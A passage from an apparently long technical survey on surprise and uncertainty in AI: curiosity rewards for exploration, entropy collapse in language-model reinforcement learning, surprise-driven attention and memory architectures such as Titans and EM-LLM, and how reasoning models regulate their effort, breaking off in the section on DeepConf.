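The predictor's error is low on observations like those it has trained on and high on unfamiliar ones. The target always gives the same output for the same input, so the prediction problem stays deterministic even when events in the game are random. However, a television that keeps showing new pictures keeps supplying unfamiliar inputs, so the reward will fall only once the predictor has learned to handle such pictures in general.

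In 2018, this method was the first to beat the average human score in Montezuma's Revenge without using demonstrations of play or access to the game's internal state. It averaged 8,152 points, compared with 4,753 for people, and one run visited all 24 rooms. Results on five other hard games were mixed. The method beat the human average on Venture and Gravitar, but on Gravitar it did not consistently beat an agent without the bonus. On Pitfall! it found no positive rewards.

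The agent's behaviour also showed that novel experiences are not always useful. After collecting all the points it could reliably get, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that such dangerous moments are hard to reach, so they remained rare in its experience and therefore novel. The agent also rarely found the way to finish the first level, which requires saving two keys for the final doors instead of using them on nearby doors for immediate points. Those points are a deceptive reward, and the novelty bonus was too small to outweigh them.

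### Rewards for learning

Information gain rewards an observation for how much it changes the agent's beliefs about how the world works, which makes it a form of Bayesian surprise. Houthooft and colleagues' method, VIME, predicts observations with a Bayesian neural network, in which each weight has a mean and a standard deviation instead of a single value:

intrinsic reward = divergence of the new beliefs about the weights from the old ones

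For example, if the belief about one weight moves from a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 to a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8, that weight contributes 0.24 bits. The reward fades once the agent has learned how a random event behaves. Computing exact beliefs about a network's weights takes too much computation, so VIME approximates them by treating the weights as independent. On simulated control tasks with a single distant goal, such as making a model cheetah run forward five units, agents that explored by adding random noise to their movements almost never succeeded. Houthooft and colleagues report significantly better results with VIME.

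An ensemble gives a cheaper estimate. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta trained five networks to predict the next observation, each from different starting weights and a different random sample of the data. The intrinsic reward is the variance of their predictions:

intrinsic reward = average of ‖one network's prediction − average prediction‖²

In unfamiliar situations the networks make different guesses. Given enough examples of a random event, they all learn to predict its average outcome, so they agree even though each prediction is still wrong.

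The table shows the difference for a lamp that is on half the time, at random. The values are for an agent that has seen the lamp on 99 times and off 99 times, with networks whose first guesses were spread evenly between 0 and 1. The count is the number of times the agent has looked.

| Intrinsic reward | First look | After 198 looks |
|---|---|---|
| Squared prediction error | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Count bonus, 0.05/√(N + 0.01) | 0.5 | 0.004 |
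| Information gain | 0.28 bits | 0.004 bits |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.083 | 0.001 |

The rows have different units, so only the change along each row is meaningful. Prediction error alone stays where it started.

Pathak and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments. In a small test with images of handwritten digits, a 0 always led to another 0, while a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. Reward for prediction error stayed higher for the 1s, but reward for disagreement fell almost to zero for both. In the maze with the television, the agent rewarded for disagreement did better than the one rewarded for prediction error, but the two performed about equally without the television. Pathak and colleagues also trained a robot arm to interact with objects on a table. After training with reward for disagreement, the arm touched unfamiliar objects in 67% of its actions, compared with 17%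 for random actions and 1% for an arm rewarded for prediction error. The last comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the two arms also used different learning algorithms.

An agent can also compute disagreement before acting, which is an advantage over prediction error, because the formula does not include the actual outcome. An agent rewarded for prediction error learns that a place was novel only after it has been there, when the place is already less novel. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) introduces Plan2Explore, an agent that avoids this delay. It learns a world model, a network that predicts the consequences of actions, and uses it to simulate sequences of actions. It then trains its exploration policy to favor the sequences on which an ensemble disagrees most. After a million steps without task reward,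 the agent received a task and learned it mainly from experience simulated in its world model. Across 20 simulated control tasks, it almost matched an agent that had received task rewards throughout.

Networks also agree when they share a mistake, so the agent may leave a place before it has learned about it and then receive no reward for returning.

Learning progress avoids comparing models with each other. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, rewarded an agent for improvements in the reliability of its predictions, instead of for the errors themselves. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, built on the idea in Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, a system that steers a robot towards situations in which its predictions are improving fastest. In its basic form:

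learning progress = prediction error before learning − prediction error after learning

An agent makes no learning progress on what it has already mastered or cannot learn, so a reward for progress disappears for both the noisy television and the bunch of keys. People seem to use a similar signal when they study words, moving on from a word once their judgement of learning stops rising.

Progress is hard to measure, and in 2017 Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues thought that no computationally feasible method existed. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) proposes one. A second network, the error model, learns to predict how large an error the previous version of the prediction network would make in each situation. The reward is the expected logarithm of that earlier error minus the logarithm of the current error. If the error falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the reward is 0.69, but if it stays the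 same on average, as it does for random images, the average reward is zero. In tests with added noise, agents using this reward explored more of a maze and earned more task reward in several Atari games than agents using earlier intrinsic rewards.

Hou and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that their reward is zero only when the information gain is zero, and is otherwise at least a fixed multiple of it. They describe the reward as rising steadily with information gain, but a lower bound doesn't establish that, because one observation could earn more reward than another even if the agent learns less from it. They still call robust exploration around noisy televisions an open problem, since most earlier remedies need strong assumptions about the environment or a lot of data to filter out noise.

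Like any rule based on recent progress, this reward can make an agent give up too early on skills that improve only after long practice.

### Choosing between habit and planning

Uncertainty can also help an agent decide whether to act from habit or to plan. Habit, which researchers call model-free control, relies on a stored estimate of how much reward each action has brought in the past. Planning, or model-based control, uses a model of the world to predict the consequences of each action. Habits are quick to use but slow to change, while planning takes more computation but can use new information immediately.

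The neuroscientists Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed in 2005 that the brain runs both a planning system and a habit system, tracks how uncertain each one's estimates are, and follows the more certain one. Planning makes better use of limited experience, so the brain follows it at first. But planning must chain many predictions together and take shortcuts, which leaves errors that more experience does not remove. The habit system's estimates keep getting more precise with practice, so the brain eventually follows them instead. For example, a driver in a new city would plan each journey from a map, but after 200 trips to work would take the usual route without thinking.

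The proposal explains a well-known result with rats. If experimenters make a food unappealing after a rat has had moderate training at pressing a lever for it, the rat presses less. After long training, the rat keeps pressing. In the model, long training has made the habit system's estimate very certain, but the estimate still reflects the food's old value. The control rule follows the more certain system, as designed, even though that certainty no longer tracks the food's current value, which the decision depends on.

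Later work has looked for this arbitration in the brain. *Importance of prefrontal meta control in human-like reinforcement learning* reviews brain-imaging studies that identified circuits associated with both systems and with the choice between them. It also suggests that reinforcement learning algorithms could benefit from similar arbitration.

### Estimating control over the environment

An agent needs to know whether its actions make a difference before it tries to improve them. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* (Sandbrink and Summerfield, 2024) gives the example of a tennis player who keeps serving faults. More practice will help if the cause is poor technique, but not if it is a strong wind. The faults look the same in both cases, so the player cannot tell from the number of errors whether more practice will help.

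An agent can estimate controllability by comparing two predictions. In experiments by Mainen, Ly, Cools and colleagues, people appeared to compare an "actor" model, which includes their own actions, with a "spectator" model, which leaves them out. Suppose one of two lamps lights up after each button press, and each lamp lights half the time. If the lamp matches the button on 90% of presses, the actor model is wrong 10% of the time and the spectator model 50%, so the actions matter. If the buttons have no effect, both models are wrong 50% of the time. The difference between the two error rates measures control, whereas either rate alone could reflect ordinary randomness.

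In *Understanding human meta-control and its pathologies using deep neural networks*, University of Oxford researchers trained people and deep reinforcement learning agents on a task in which the effect of their actions on events changed over time. Doing well required noticing how much control they had and adjusting their choices. The agents could solve the task only when the researchers built them to explicitly predict action prediction errors, which are roughly mismatches between the action an agent chose and the one that took effect. Neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex respond to these errors.

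With this extra prediction, the agents adapted to changes in control much as people did. When the researchers trained agents to overestimate or underestimate their control, the agents developed faults that partly matched the behaviour of people who reported depressive, anxious or compulsive traits. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the signal and the behaviour changed with it.

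The result suggests that a network trained on reward alone may not learn to monitor what it needs to, even when its experience contains the necessary information. Explicit error prediction may not always be necessary, though, since a larger network, more training or a different task might produce the same ability without it.

### Entropy in the training of language models

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, each token is an action, and the reward usually depends on whether the final answer is right. The model explores by sampling different tokens, so developers often use the average token entropy to measure how much it is still exploring.

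Entropy tends to fall during this training. The model writes several answers to each question, and training raises the probability of the tokens in the successful ones. Suppose a model initially uses one approach to a problem 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. In eight attempts, it has a 98% chance of trying the second approach at least once. If training reduces the second approach to 1%, that chance falls to 8%. The model then rarely tries the second approach, even on problems where it would work, so training has little opportunity to restore it.

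*What Broke & Why* (2026) records a case in which the entropy of a search agent fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps, and the agent stopped exploring. It is a single run, but the pattern is common. According to the summary in *R^3* (2026), Cui and colleagues found in 2025 that entropy collapses early in training and that performance then stops improving too soon. Their paper, *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, fits the relationship between performance R and entropy H with a simple curve:

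R = −a × eᴴ + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.9, for instance, performance would rise from 0.41 to 0.57 as entropy fell from 0.5 to 0.1. At zero entropy, it would reach only 0.60. On this account, a model gains performance by losing entropy, so its performance reaches a ceiling when no entropy is left.

The curve describes ordinary training, so it doesn't show whether adding entropy would raise the ceiling. Falling entropy is also partly a sign of success, since a model that has learned the right method should use it more often. Entropy measures how varied the model's choices are, but not whether the unusual ones are worth trying.

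Some tokens matter more than others for exploration. Wang and colleagues (2025) found that most tokens in a reasoning trace have low entropy, because they complete a word or a standard phrase. A small share, called "forking tokens", have high entropy and determine which way the reasoning goes. When they updated models using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy, the models did about as well as with ordinary training, or better. An average over all tokens therefore mixes a few important choices with many trivial ones.

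The point in the trace at which a model explores may also matter. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) branched a model's answers to multiple-choice questions into several continuations, either near the start, where entropy was high, or later, where it was low. A majority vote over the continuations was more accurate when the branching was early. The study recommends exploring early in an answer and sticking to the best option later. But early branches also have more text left in which to differ, so the experiment does not show that entropy caused the advantage.

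### Exploration bonuses for language models

The traditional way to prevent this collapse is to add an entropy bonus:

total reward = task reward + β × entropy

*Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) argues that the entropy bonus becomes fragile when reasoning traces are long. At each step, a language model chooses among a very large number of tokens, nearly all of which would be nonsense. The easiest way to raise entropy is to give every token a little probability.

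Suppose a model assigns 99% of its probability to one sensible token. If the other 1% goes to a single reasonable alternative, the entropy is 0.08 bits. If it is spread evenly over 100,000 irrelevant tokens, the entropy is 0.25 bits, so the entropy bonus is three times as large. With a 1% chance of an irrelevant token at each step, a 20-token answer has an 18% chance of containing at least one, and a 1,000-token trace contains about ten on average.

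The paper also shows training in which an entropy bonus pushed a model to choose tokens uniformly at random. The outcome depends heavily on β, since a small value may fail to stop the collapse and a large one may destroy the model's ability to reason. This is good evidence against a uniform bonus on every token, but not against exploration bonuses in general.

*PAEC* (2026) shares the objection and proposes a more selective method. It identifies positions that are likely to affect later reasoning and penalises the model only when entropy there falls below a minimum. This fits the findings about forking tokens, but the training system has to recognise which positions matter. *LaDi-RL* (2026) moves exploration away from tokens. The model varies an internal representation of its reasoning in several steps instead of choosing randomly between words. This improved both accuracy on a single attempt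 and the chance that at least one of several attempts was right. Both measures matter because a bonus that only made answers more varied could raise the second while lowering the first.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a 2025 method that returns to counting. It gives a bonus for final answers the model has rarely produced, during training so far or in the current batch of attempts. Counting suits mathematics problems because the final answer is often a single number, so different derivations of it count as the same outcome. Rewording an answer gets no bonus, which avoids one of the main faults of token entropy. The method reduced the collapse and improved accuracy. But there are usually far more wrong answers than right ones, so a model could keep getting the bonus by making new mistakes unless the reward for being correct outweighs it.

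## Surprise as a guide to attention and memory

An exploration bonus changes what an agent does next. Surprise can also determine which observations it examines, stores and studies again. No agent can examine or keep everything, so the signal has to pick out the observations that will be useful later.

### Where people look

Itti and Baldi tested whether Bayesian surprise predicts where people look. Eight people watched video clips of crowded outdoor scenes, television and video games while a camera tracked their right eye. There were 50 clips, and four people watched each one. A program computed the surprise in each patch of the picture, meaning how far each new frame shifted simple beliefs about the patch's colour, motion and other basic features. Whenever a viewer's gaze jumped, the researchers compared the surprise where it landed with the surprise at random spots.

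Of the 10,192 gaze jumps, 72% landed on spots that were more surprising than average, rising to 84% for jumps where all four viewers chose the same place. The study tested five other predictors: variation in brightness, edges, local entropy, motion, and saliency, which measures how much a patch stands out. Surprise distinguished human from random gaze nearly 20% better than saliency, the runner-up, and 60% better than entropy, the best of the three predictors that ignore change over time. A light that keeps blinking against a still background soon stops being surprising but remains salient.

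The study doesn't show that surprise itself drew the viewers' eyes, because surprising patches often contain people or moving objects. Viewers may look at these because of what they mean, which the measure doesn't capture. A map of where the other three viewers looked predicted gaze better than surprise did, so the measure misses some of what leads viewers to look at the same places.

Moderately surprising events can hold attention better than highly surprising ones. In *Macaques preferentially attend to intermediately surprising information*, monkeys were more likely to look away from very predictable or very unexpected events. This pattern remained after statistical controls when the researchers computed surprisal from how often each event occurred, but not when they computed it from which event followed which. Surprise can also impair perception. *Violating statistical structure impairs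 detection of deviant and incidental events* reports that unexpected changes made people worse at detecting other events, even when the changes happened in the same place and gave people no reason to shift attention elsewhere.

### Attention as a weight on prediction errors

Predictive processing is a theory in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and revises its beliefs to reduce the errors. Harriet Feldman and Karl Friston proposed in 2010 that attention is the weight the brain gives to a prediction error, according to how reliable it expects the error to be. The theory measures reliability as precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. In a simple case, the weight serves as the learning rate, the share of the error that the brain adds to its old belief:

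weight = precision of the evidence / (precision of the evidence + precision of the old belief)

Suppose a walker expects a signpost to be 10 metres away, with a variance of 4, and it appears to be 14 metres away. In clear air, where the evidence has a variance of 1, the error gets a weight of 0.8 and the new belief is 13.2 metres. In fog, where the variance is 16, the same error gets a weight of 0.2, a quarter as much, and the new belief is 10.8 metres. A brain that worked this way would largely ignore a television showing static, because it would expect the errors to be unreliable.

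The philosophers Ransom, Fazelpour and Mole argued in 2017 that this theory cannot explain voluntary attention. At a party, for example, someone can choose to follow the quieter of two conversations, although it provides the less reliable signal. The philosopher Andy Clark defended the theory against this objection in *Predictions, precision, and agentive attention*. One possible reply is that a decision to listen is itself a prediction about what one will hear, which raises the expected reliability of matching sounds. But if expected reliability can rise whenever a person wants it to, the claim that it explains attention becomes hard to test.

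*The Many Faces of Attention* raises a different problem, based on illusions that combine two senses. In the McGurk effect, seeing a speaker's lips form one syllable changes the syllable a listener hears. The brain weights sight and sound differently in this illusion, yet attention does not shift as the theory predicts. Bowman, Filetti and colleagues (2013), in *Attention is more than prediction precision*, point to large brain responses to frequent targets. People can predict such targets, so there should be little error for attention to amplify. Expected reliability may well influence attention, but these cases count against treating the two as the same.

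### Replaying surprising experiences

Many reinforcement learning agents store their experiences and train on random samples of them. Each stored item, called a transition, records a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) introduced a method that samples a transition more often if the agent predicted its reward badly:

priority p = |prediction error| + a small constant

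chance of sampling transition i = pᵢ^α / Σ pₖ^α

The constant gives every transition some chance of selection. The exponent α sets how strongly the priorities affect selection, and at α = 0 all transitions are equally likely.

This sampling biases what the agent learns. Suppose a lever gives a reward of 10 on one press in ten and nothing otherwise, so a press is worth 1 on average. The agent has stored one win and nine losses, and it correctly estimates the value of a press as 1. Its error is 9 for the win and −1 for each loss. With α = 1, and ignoring the small constant, the win makes up half of all samples instead of a tenth. Training on these samples pushes the estimate up until it settles at 2.5.

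The correction is to make frequently sampled transitions count for less:

weight of transition i = (1 / (N × chance of sampling i))^β

N is the number of stored transitions, and the agent divides all the weights by the largest one. With β = 1, the win has one ninth the weight of a loss. The upward pull from the win (0.5 × 1/9 × 9) then equals the downward pull from the losses (0.5 × 1 × 1), so the estimate stays at 1. In practice, β starts lower and reaches 1 only at the end of training. Prioritising still helps after this correction because a neural network can learn a surprising case more safely in many small steps than in a few large ones.

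Even with the correction, the agent in the example spends half its samples on the win, though it has nothing left to learn about the lever. This is a form of the noisy-TV problem. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) instead bases priority on epistemic uncertainty, which falls as the agent learns. The stored errors can also be out of date, because the agent recalculates an error only when it replays that transition. *Actor Prioritized Experience Replay* (2022) notes that transitions with high initial errors therefore get most of the updates, and that the agent will overfit to them unless α spreads the sampling out. Prioritized replay remains in use, and *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapts it to training language models.

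### A memory that learns while the model reads

Most language models are transformers, whose central operation is also called attention but differs from attention in psychology. A transformer computes a query, a key and a value for each token, each a list of numbers. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens so far, converts the match scores into weights that sum to 1, and uses them to average the values. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. The weights depend on how well each key matches the query, not on whether the token was surprising. A transformer also computes many sets of weights at once, so it has no single focus like a person's.

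Comparing every token with all the earlier ones is expensive, and doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, therefore combine attention over a limited stretch of text with a small neural network that serves as a long-term memory. The weights of this network, M, change as the model reads. It learns to produce a token's value v when given its key k:

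loss = ‖M(k) − v‖²

The surprise of a token is the gradient of this loss, which shows how each weight in the memory would have to change to reduce the error. The memory then updates in two steps:

S = η × previous S − θ × gradient

new M = (1 − α) × old M + S

Here θ sets how strongly the memory responds to the current token, η how much of the earlier surprise carries over (the momentum), and α how much the memory forgets. The model learns during training how to set all three for each token.

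Suppose the memory is a single weight W that starts at 0, every key is 1, η is 0.5, and θ and α are both 0.1. The gradient is then 2(W − v). The table shows what happens when two tokens both have a value of 1, and when the second has a value of 0.2 instead.

| | Gradient | S | New W |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token, v = 1 | −2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Second token, v = 1 | −1.6 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| Second token if v = 0.2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.28 |

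Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni added momentum so that the memory would also record what comes just after a surprise, as people remember a whole episode and not only its surprising start. The last row casts doubt on this explanation. The memory already predicts the second token perfectly, but momentum still moves W away from the second token's value and towards the first's. This strengthens the record of the earlier surprise, while the later token can enter the memory only through its own gradient. Momentum still seems to help. Removing momentum lowered accuracy on a long-text test from 92.7% to 87.1%, and removing forgetting lowered it to 85.6%.

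In one set of tests, models had to find a fact hidden in irrelevant text. On the hardest version, with 16,000 tokens, Titans scored 95.2% with attention and 80.6% with the memory alone, while three earlier models with fixed-size memories scored zero. On BABILong, a benchmark that requires combining facts scattered through a long document, Behrouz and colleagues report that Titans beat much larger models, including GPT-4, with and without fine-tuning.

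### Replications and successors of Titans

The Titans paper came without code, so when Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) rebuilt the model for *Titans Revisited*, they had to guess at several details, including the number of attention layers. Titans was about level with an ordinary transformer at predicting missing words and fell slightly short of an established model at recommending films. The memory helped in both tasks. In film recommendation, it raised the score from 0.34 to 0.43 on a measure of how highly the model ranked the right film. But when they froze the rest of the model and let only the memory keep learning from new text, performance did not improve and eventually declined. They used sequences of at most 512 tokens, so they did not test the claims about very long texts.

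Other tests found that storing information was easier than using it. In *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), a small Titans model memorised sets of 10 to 50 facts perfectly but recalled only 0% to 40% of them when it had to complete a statement. In *On Memory*, Laird and Clark (2025) added several kinds of memory to a model that predicts what an agent will see as it moves through a maze. The predicted images were mostly worse with the Titans memory than with no added memory. Laird and Clark suggest that early, surprising scenes crowded out the recent ones that matter most for predicting the next image, but they didn't test this and also mention a possible fault in how the memory was trained.

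*ATLAS* (Behrouz, Li and colleagues, 2025), which presents a successor from Google, argues that Titans memorises individual tokens and misses their context because each update considers only one token. The ATLAS model instead minimises the error over a window of recent tokens. It performed about as well as Titans on BABILong up to a million tokens, and at ten million it stayed above 80% while Titans declined. But on six tests of recalling details from a text, transformers averaged 53.6%, Titans 42.3% and ATLAS 43.7%, so ATLAS closed only about an eighth of the gap between Titans and transformers. *Nested Learning* (2025) reports that another successor, Hope, also beat Titans, particularly on longer texts.

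Results from 2026 are more mixed. *Titan-Llama* (2026) added memory modules to an existing Llama model with a billion parameters and trained only the modules. On some long-text tasks, the modified model beat the same kind of model with full attention. A frozen model can therefore benefit from such a memory if the memory is trained to work with it. Di Nepi and colleagues' experiment may have lacked that training. But *ParaTTT* (2026) found that its own deep memory scored within a point of Gated DeltaNet, a model with a simpler memory, on a long-text benchmark, and that ordinary attention did best at the largest size tested.

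### Cutting text into episodes

Surprise can also mark where one memory should end and the next begin. Fountas, Benfeghoul and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like Episodic Memory for Infinite Context LLMs*, built EM-LLM, which divides a long text into episodes and brings back the relevant ones when the model needs them. A new episode starts at a token whose surprisal exceeds a moving threshold:

threshold = recent average surprisal + γ × recent standard deviation

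If recent tokens average 3 bits of surprise with a standard deviation of 2, and γ is 1, the threshold is 5 bits, so any token the model gave a probability below 1 in 32 starts a new episode. A second step can shift the boundaries so that the tokens within an episode are more similar to each other. To continue a text, the model retrieves the episodes that best match its current query and, in some versions, the episodes next to them.

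Fountas and colleagues compared the boundaries with those that people marked in three podcasts. Boundaries based on surprisal were closer to the human ones than boundaries at fixed intervals, which did worse than random ones. This suggests that surprisal is a useful guide to where people perceive a new event. However, three podcasts are a small sample, and a change of topic could both raise surprisal and lead people to mark a boundary.

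EM-LLM was compared mainly with InfLLM, which retrieves blocks of fixed length. On LongBench, a set of long-text tasks, EM-LLM had a higher average score with all five language models tested, but only by 0.2 to 1.8 points. This comparison used the best version of EM-LLM for each model. Gains were larger on some retrieval tasks. With Llama 3.1, for example, accuracy at looking up values in a long list rose from 81% to 90%. EM-LLM also beat a standard document-retrieval system and, on most tasks, a model that read the whole text at once.

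### When noise is surprising

Typing errors are surprising too. If a model gives a misspelled token a probability of 1 in 1,000, the token's surprisal is about 10 bits, enough to start a new episode mid-sentence in the example above. EM-LLM's moving threshold gives some protection against steady noise, because a long run of random characters raises the average. Titans has no fixed limit on how strongly a token can affect the memory, and with θ held constant, an error ten times as large produces a change ten times as large. The model can learn to lower θ for familiar kinds of noise, but an attacker can choose strings unlike anything in the training data.

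*It's All Connected* (2025) proposes limiting the influence of extreme tokens by replacing the squared error with the Huber loss, whose gradient grows with the error only up to a chosen limit. With a limit of 1, an error of 10 changes the memory no more than an error of 1. But the limit also applies to rare but important facts, because the size of the error does not distinguish them from noise.

*AURA* (2026) describes a robot memory that uses surprise as only one input when selecting what to store. A small network receives the current camera image, what the robot last retrieved from memory, and a measure of how surprising the image is compared with recent ones, then outputs whether to store anything. Training penalises the network for storing more often than a set limit. Such a network can learn that some surprising images are useless if its training includes examples of them.

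Surprise can also fail to select what matters. Swamynathan (2026), in *SR-TTT Does Not Learn Retrieval*, retracted an earlier claim that saving surprising tokens in a separate store helped a language model with only 15.8 million parameters recall a hidden code. The apparent gain of up to 23 percentage points came mainly from an indexing error that let the model copy an answer it was already reading. In the corrected tests, the model never recalled a complete code, even when the code was certain to be in the store. Codes near the start of a text almost never entered the store, because the memory had not yet learned anything and every token was surprising. Codes in the middle of longer texts entered it about half the time. Swamynathan suggests that Titans may share this bias against early information but did not test it.

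*Can an LLM dream?* (2026) tested how much different kinds of bad text harm an agent's memory. The agent rewrote its notes each night from conversations in which the researchers had corrupted 40% of the material. Unrelated text did little damage to recall, and in one run the agent labelled much of it as corrupted without being told to look for errors. Plausible but false details lowered recall by 17 percentage points. When an intact copy of the answer remained, the agent answered 40% of questions correctly if the other copies contained false details, and 79% if they had been replaced with unrelated text. This suggests that rejecting the most surprising text would offer little protection, because the false details, which did the most harm, looked normal. The agent did not use surprise to choose what to remember, so the experiment does not show how much nonsense a surprise-driven memory would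 store.

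## How language models regulate their reasoning effort

A standard neural network does the same amount of computation for every input of a given size, however hard it is. Researchers tried to change this well before language models wrote reasoning traces. In 2016 Alex Graves proposed adaptive computation time, which lets a network process the same input several times before moving on. After each pass the network outputs a number between 0 and 1, and it moves on once these numbers add up to almost 1. If they are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, for example, it makes three passes. Training penalises extra passes, so the network learns to use them on inputs where they help. Early exit applies a similar idea to a network's layers. Classifiers attached to intermediate layers each make a prediction, and the network skips the remaining layers once a prediction is confident enough. In 2022 Schuster and colleagues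 built a language model that used early exit to process easy tokens with fewer layers than hard ones.

These methods change how much computation the model spends on each token. A model that writes a reasoning trace can also change how many tokens it writes, and the effort settings in current products mainly influence this number.

### Effort settings in current products

Developers now largely let the model decide how much to reason. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a guide for programmers who use Claude, the model determines for each request whether to think and how much. It may answer a simple factual question immediately but reason at length about a difficult debugging task. The programmer can choose one of five effort levels, from "low" to "max", but no level guarantees that the model will think. Anthropic's *Effort*, a companion guide, describes the setting as "a behavioral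 signal, not a strict token budget". At a low level, Claude still thinks about sufficiently difficult problems, but less than it would at a higher level.

OpenAI offers up to seven levels of reasoning effort for its GPT models, from "none" to "max", although its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, does not accept "none". Within a level, the models also use fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on complex ones. A single answer can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, the Gemini 3 and 2.5 models also adapt their reasoning to the complexity of the request by default. Google used to let programmers set a token budget, which for Gemini 2.5 Pro ranged from 128 to 32,768 tokens. The model could overshoot or undershoot this budget, and from Gemini 3 onwards Google recommends levels instead.

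All three companies also let programmers set a hard limit on the total number of tokens, but the limit only cuts the model off. If a model reaches it while still reasoning, the user may pay for the reasoning and get no answer.

Anthropic does not name the signal Claude uses to decide how much to reason. Its guide mentions both the complexity of the request and whether deeper reasoning would improve the answer, which are different quantities. OpenAI and Google are just as general about how their models adjust their reasoning. A model may compute something like confidence internally, or it may have learned in training which kinds of request tend to benefit from longer reasoning. Outsiders cannot tell from these descriptions whether the signal tracks the benefit of more thinking, and can only measure the results.

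Anthropic advises programmers to choose an effort level by running their own tasks at several levels. Claude Fable 5.2 makes most of its capability gains by "high", the middle level. Above that, the gains are uneven, and "max" often costs more than the level below for only a small improvement. At low effort, Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, is more likely to skip searches or checks, or to stop early, in long agent tasks.

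How much Claude thinks does not always clearly depend on the difficulty of the work. It tends to think less per request as a conversation grows longer, although later requests are not necessarily easier. In Anthropic's tests, adding "Answer directly without deliberating" to a request did not stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above.

### Which attempts run long

In 2025, de Varda and colleagues reported that models tend to write longer reasoning traces on problems that take people longer. This could mean models and people regulate their effort in similar ways. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* reanalysed part of the same data and found a difference that was not visible in the overall match.

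The study tested six open models that write reasoning traces, including DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Its main test used 400 visual puzzles, in which the solver works out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another and then produces the answer grid. People made 4,091 attempts at these puzzles. The study also used 144 short stories that call for physical or social inferences, and 86 relational reasoning problems. It measured people's effort in seconds and models' effort in tokens. Since these units are not comparable, it compared each group's successful attempts with that group's failures.

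On the visual puzzles, models tended to write longer traces where people took longer, but the rank correlations were only 0.16 to 0.30. The models' failed traces were much longer than their successful ones, by 1.5 to 3.1 standard deviations in the four models with the most data. People's failed attempts were slightly shorter than their successful ones, by 0.1 standard deviations.

Part of the models' gap comes from difficulty, because hard puzzles take longer and cause more failures. The study therefore also compared attempts at the same problem. The table shows the study's separate estimates for people and models, converted to percentages.

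| Task | People's successes, compared with their failures | Models' successes, compared with their failures |
|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | 27% longer | 21% shorter |
| Everyday inferences | 11% longer | 28% shorter |
| Relational reasoning | 52% longer | 36% longer |

People and models show opposite patterns most clearly on the visual puzzles. On the everyday inferences, the figure for people could be due to chance, but the difference between people and models was statistically reliable.

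On relational reasoning, people and models both spent longer on the attempts that succeeded. In a joint analysis of the 58 problems that both groups had attempted, however, the models' failures were longer than their successes. But this analysis assigns each problem the same difficulty for people and models, and estimates it mostly from the much larger number of human attempts. If a problem is hard only for models, their long traces on it will look like excessive persistence. Each model also made only five to eight errors on this task, so a few more could change the result.

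The evidence from the visual puzzles is also limited. The four models with the most data solved only about 5% to 20% of the puzzles, so the comparison rests on few successes. Each model attempted each puzzle only once, so the analysis compares one model's success with another model's failure and doesn't show how a single model's successful attempts differ from its failed ones.

People did not always give up quickly when they failed. They typically made 16 changes to the grid in the fastest quarter of their failed attempts and 79 in the slowest quarter. Adjusting for the number of changes reduced the extra time on successful attempts by about half. Some of the extra time may have gone into drawing the answer, which someone who gives up early never finishes.

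The models' failed traces also differed in wording from successful traces of the same length. They contained more words such as "wait" and "hmm" on the visual puzzles, and more repeated phrases on relational reasoning.

A model's failed attempts can run longer than its successful ones even if it isn't wasting effort. Someone looking for a lost key stops when they find it, so their failed searches tend to last longer even if they search sensibly. A model that stops when it reaches an answer it trusts would show the same pattern. Whether it should have stopped sooner depends on how much its chance of success was still rising. In an experiment by Vankov and colleagues (2026), which the study cites, greater reasoning effort made little difference to accuracy on five of six tasks.

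Confidence ratings give more direct evidence that models have weak control over their reasoning effort. Cao and colleagues compared nine models' confidence ratings with the length of their reasoning and found that the pattern varied by developer. Anthropic's models often wrote shorter traces on the problems where they reported the most confidence, as a sensible rule for allocating effort would predict, but several open models wrote longer traces on those problems.

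Models may also use reasoning strategies less effectively than people do. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025), Kargupta and colleagues labelled the reasoning of people and models with elements drawn from cognitive science, including metacognitive controls, ways of organising information and operations for transforming it. These elements predicted correct answers better in people than in models. This may be because a model can write the words that usually accompany a strategy without getting its benefit. For example, a trace may contain "let me check this" and then repeat the original mistake.

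### DeepConf and the effect of length

If a model does not regulate its own effort well, a separate program can do it instead. A common way to spend more computation on a question is to sample several reasoning traces and take a majority vote on the answer. Some programs save computation by ending the sampling once the votes agree. DeepConf, which Fu and colleagues introduced in *Deep Think with Confidence*, looks inside the traces and tries to identify the bad ones. At each position, it takes the k most probable next tokens and computes:

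token confidence = −(1/k) × Σ log p

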